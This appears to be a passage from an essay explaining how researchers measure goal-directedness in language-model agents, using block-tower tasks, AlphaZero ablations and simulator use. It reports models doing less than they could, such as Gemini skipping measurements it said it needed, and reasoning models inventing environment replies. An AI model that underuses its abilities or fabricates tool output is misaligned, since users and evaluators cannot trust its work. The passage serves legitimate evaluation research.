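In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors. Suppose that picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and that a model which measures carefully could average 17.2 cm. If it actually averages 16.1 cm, its score is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5. A second model that also averages 16.1 cm scores 1 if it is so bad at combining measurements that it couldn't have done better.

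Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight models by testing the parts of each task separately. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without doing so. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" helped, but they still fell short of their estimated abilities.

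Goal-directedness scores did not always match performance. In a task where one action in five went wrong at random, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers when that was its only job, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

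All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. The researchers left out models trained specifically for reasoning because these often invented the environment's replies. The tests measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a low score could also reflect a competing goal from training, such as keeping answers short.

This definition changes how to interpret the removal experiments. Taking away AlphaZero's simulator lowers both its results and the best results it could achieve, and goal-directedness depends on the ratio of the two. The raw network could still score close to 1 if it plays about as well as a system with its abilities can. Its lower Elo rating would then reflect a loss of capability rather than goal-directedness. Nobody seems to have measured this for a chess program, and chess doesn't divide into separate subtasks as neatly as stacking blocks does.

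If an agent ignores a simulator it could use well, that counts against its goal-directedness, because the definition covers the use of available resources. GPT-5 seldom used the optional simulator in Qian and colleagues' experiment, but it did worse when it had to simulate, so it may have lacked the ability to use the simulator well.

On this account, the persistent airline agent could be fully goal-directed if its poor plans were the best it could make. If it could have read the fare conditions but didn't, its score would be lower, no matter how many times it retried.

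Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the models could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, the models that were more willing to rebuild also scored higher on the main tasks.

An agent can persist without pursuing a goal, though. Some of the weaker models, when asked to estimate the height of a single block, kept taking measurements because they were stuck repeating their own output. The airline agent might keep trying for the same reason. We could check by telling it that the passenger no longer wants to travel. An agent pursuing the passenger's goal should stop looking for flights, while one stuck in a loop would probably try to book another.
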